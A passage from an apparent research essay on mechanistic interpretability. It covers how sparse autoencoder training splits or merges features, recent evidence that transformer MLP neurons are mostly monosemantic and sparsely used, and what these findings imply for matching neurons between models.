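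A split can reflect real distinctions, as with base64, but the autoencoder's training also creates splits. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models training as a choice of how many learned features to assign to each feature in the data. Suppose one feature occurs on 90% of inputs and another on 10%, and the error on a feature is 1/*n* if it gets *n* learned features. With four learned features available, assigning three to the common feature and one to the rare one gives an average error of 0.9/3 + 0.1/1 = 0.40, while assigning two to each gives 0.50. The autoencoder with the lower error therefore has three similar learned features for the common feature.

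The sparsity penalty can also cause an autoencoder to combine features that should be separate. Suppose that "red" and "triangle" have directions at right angles, and that an image contains both at strength 1. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, but a single "red triangle" feature halfway between them can represent both with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, which adds less. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes such composite features, as well as general features that stop firing wherever a more specific feature can take over. In a search, the composite would have a cosine of about 0.71 with both "red" and "triangle" in another autoencoder, but it would not be a good match for either.

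Some researchers change the training to prevent this. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that merges redundant features, and applies it most strongly to features with similar output directions so that distinct features stay separate. If two near-duplicates disappear after such a change, or with a different seed or dictionary size, they probably reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

### The 2026 case for neurons

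Neurons don't depend on a second model's training, so they avoid these problems. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are also as good as learned features for locating a behaviour in the model. The researchers looked for a small set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, the model should score "are" higher than "is" after "The parents".

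Using 300 pairs of sentences, they estimated how much each neuron contributes to this difference in scores. They then left the top contributors unchanged, fixed all the other neurons at their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly the whole difference, and fixing those 200 instead removed nearly all of it. They count a neuron separately at each token position. Sets of learned features had to be about as large to do the same.

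Earlier studies had found neurons much less efficient, partly because they used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector instead of its hidden units. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many output entries as hidden units. This supports the earlier caution about applying the results of Wu and colleagues and Dalvi and colleagues to MLP neurons. However, even in a small set, a neuron that helps with plural verbs could do something unrelated in other texts, and the test sentences followed only four templates.

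Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to closely related inputs. Around 7% do two related things, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, Bricken and colleagues in 2023 rated the median neuron of their small model at 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts responding to related things as well during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated inputs.

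Cammarata also reinterprets some of the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a car feature that seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons and recovered in later layers. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with a modified architecture and the same size and training data.

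Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects little superposition among neurons, but does expect it in the residual stream. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has a greater need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. That would fit Arora and colleagues' result, since an MLP layer's output goes into the residual stream.

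Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

To find out why a neuron fires, researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these traces into "modes". Two passages about unrelated subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were still polysemantic.

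They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this an easy test. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This suggests that a neuron's effect on a given token is usually easy to interpret, though the same neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts.

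They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. A fact may therefore have no single counterpart in another model, even if each of those neurons has one.

### How much depends on the model and the text

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, they fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share fell with size but the number grew:

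| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even 21.5% is much larger than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Their figure also leaves out an expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, though ranking them all together reduced the required share to 12%.

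These results make it harder to call large models simple, but they don't contradict Cammarata's estimate. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token, each with one clear function. The fixed percentage is also a slightly stricter limit for larger models, because their loss is already lower.

inneratom-ai also found that neurons in experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when the same tokens were grouped by a standard clustering method instead of the router, so much of their apparent cleanness there came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't tested this in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

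testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the results may also depend on the choice of text. Interpretability is most useful for anticipating how models behave in unexpected situations, so ordinary documents may be too easy a test. The post proposes testing on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to make a model ignore its rules. It reports no experiments. But the BERT neurons described earlier, which seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset, show that the concern is reasonable.

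### Consequences for similarity search

The dispute is mostly about single models, so we can only infer what it means for matching neurons between models. If Cammarata is right, the low number of matches is the most puzzling result. Dravid and colleagues found mutual nearest neighbours for just 5.3% of the neurons in Pythia-410M, even between models that differed only in their seed. If about 90% of neurons in those models also have one main function, mixing can't be the main reason so few of them match.

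One possible reason is that one network divides a subject more finely than another. Cammarata finds that a small image network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds. Suppose the first network's neuron covers four equally common kinds, and the second network has a neuron for each. Even if all five neurons are clean, the first has a correlation of only about 0.5 with each of the others when cars are rare in the probe images. At most one of the four can be its mutual nearest neighbour. Comparing the first neuron with the sum of the other four would reveal the match.

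Weak activations could be another reason. Cammarata's estimate depends on how many of them are counted, while Pearson correlation includes them all. Two neurons could do the same job when they fire strongly and still have a low correlation because of small, unrelated activations on millions of other tokens. Setting activations below the same percentile to zero in both networks, and in the chance baseline, would show how much these weak activations affect the correlation. For gated neurons, we should do this separately for each pole.

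If neurons have a few distinct modes, as Tigges and colleagues report, we could search for a matching neuron for each mode. For the neuron that responds to cats and cars, we would correlate its activations once on inputs without cars and once on inputs without cats. The neuron for cats and dogs might match in the first search but not in the second, a difference that a single correlation over all inputs hides.

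inneratom-ai's results suggest that each match explains less in a larger model, because many more neurons contribute to each prediction. Mixture-of-experts models add a practical problem, because a neuron has no activation on tokens that the router sends to other experts. Recording zeros for those tokens is accurate, since the neuron adds nothing to the output, but two neurons may then correlate mainly because their experts receive the same kinds of token. Recomputing the correlation on only the tokens that reach both neurons would separate the effect of routing from similarity between the neurons themselves. Repeating a search on the unusual texts that testingthewaters lists would also be useful, because two neurons that respond similarly to ordinary documents may respond differently to an attempt to bypass a model's rules.

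If the polysemanticity objection is right, learned features are better units to compare than neurons. But a match between two models is convincing only if the feature also recurs across seeds within each model. To compare the two approaches fairly, we would search for neurons, poles and learned features in the same pair of models, with the same tokens, the same number of candidates and a chance baseline for each.

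It would also help to rate matched and unmatched neurons by the same standard. If the unmatched neurons were just as clean, networks probably divide up the same subjects differently, but much more mixing in the unmatched neurons would support the objection. Dravid and colleagues' test on image models points towards more mixing, since a single visual feature explained fewer of the unmatched neurons as the models grew. Their test required one feature to explain all 20 of a neuron's top images, so it may have failed some neurons that respond to several things Cammarata would call related.
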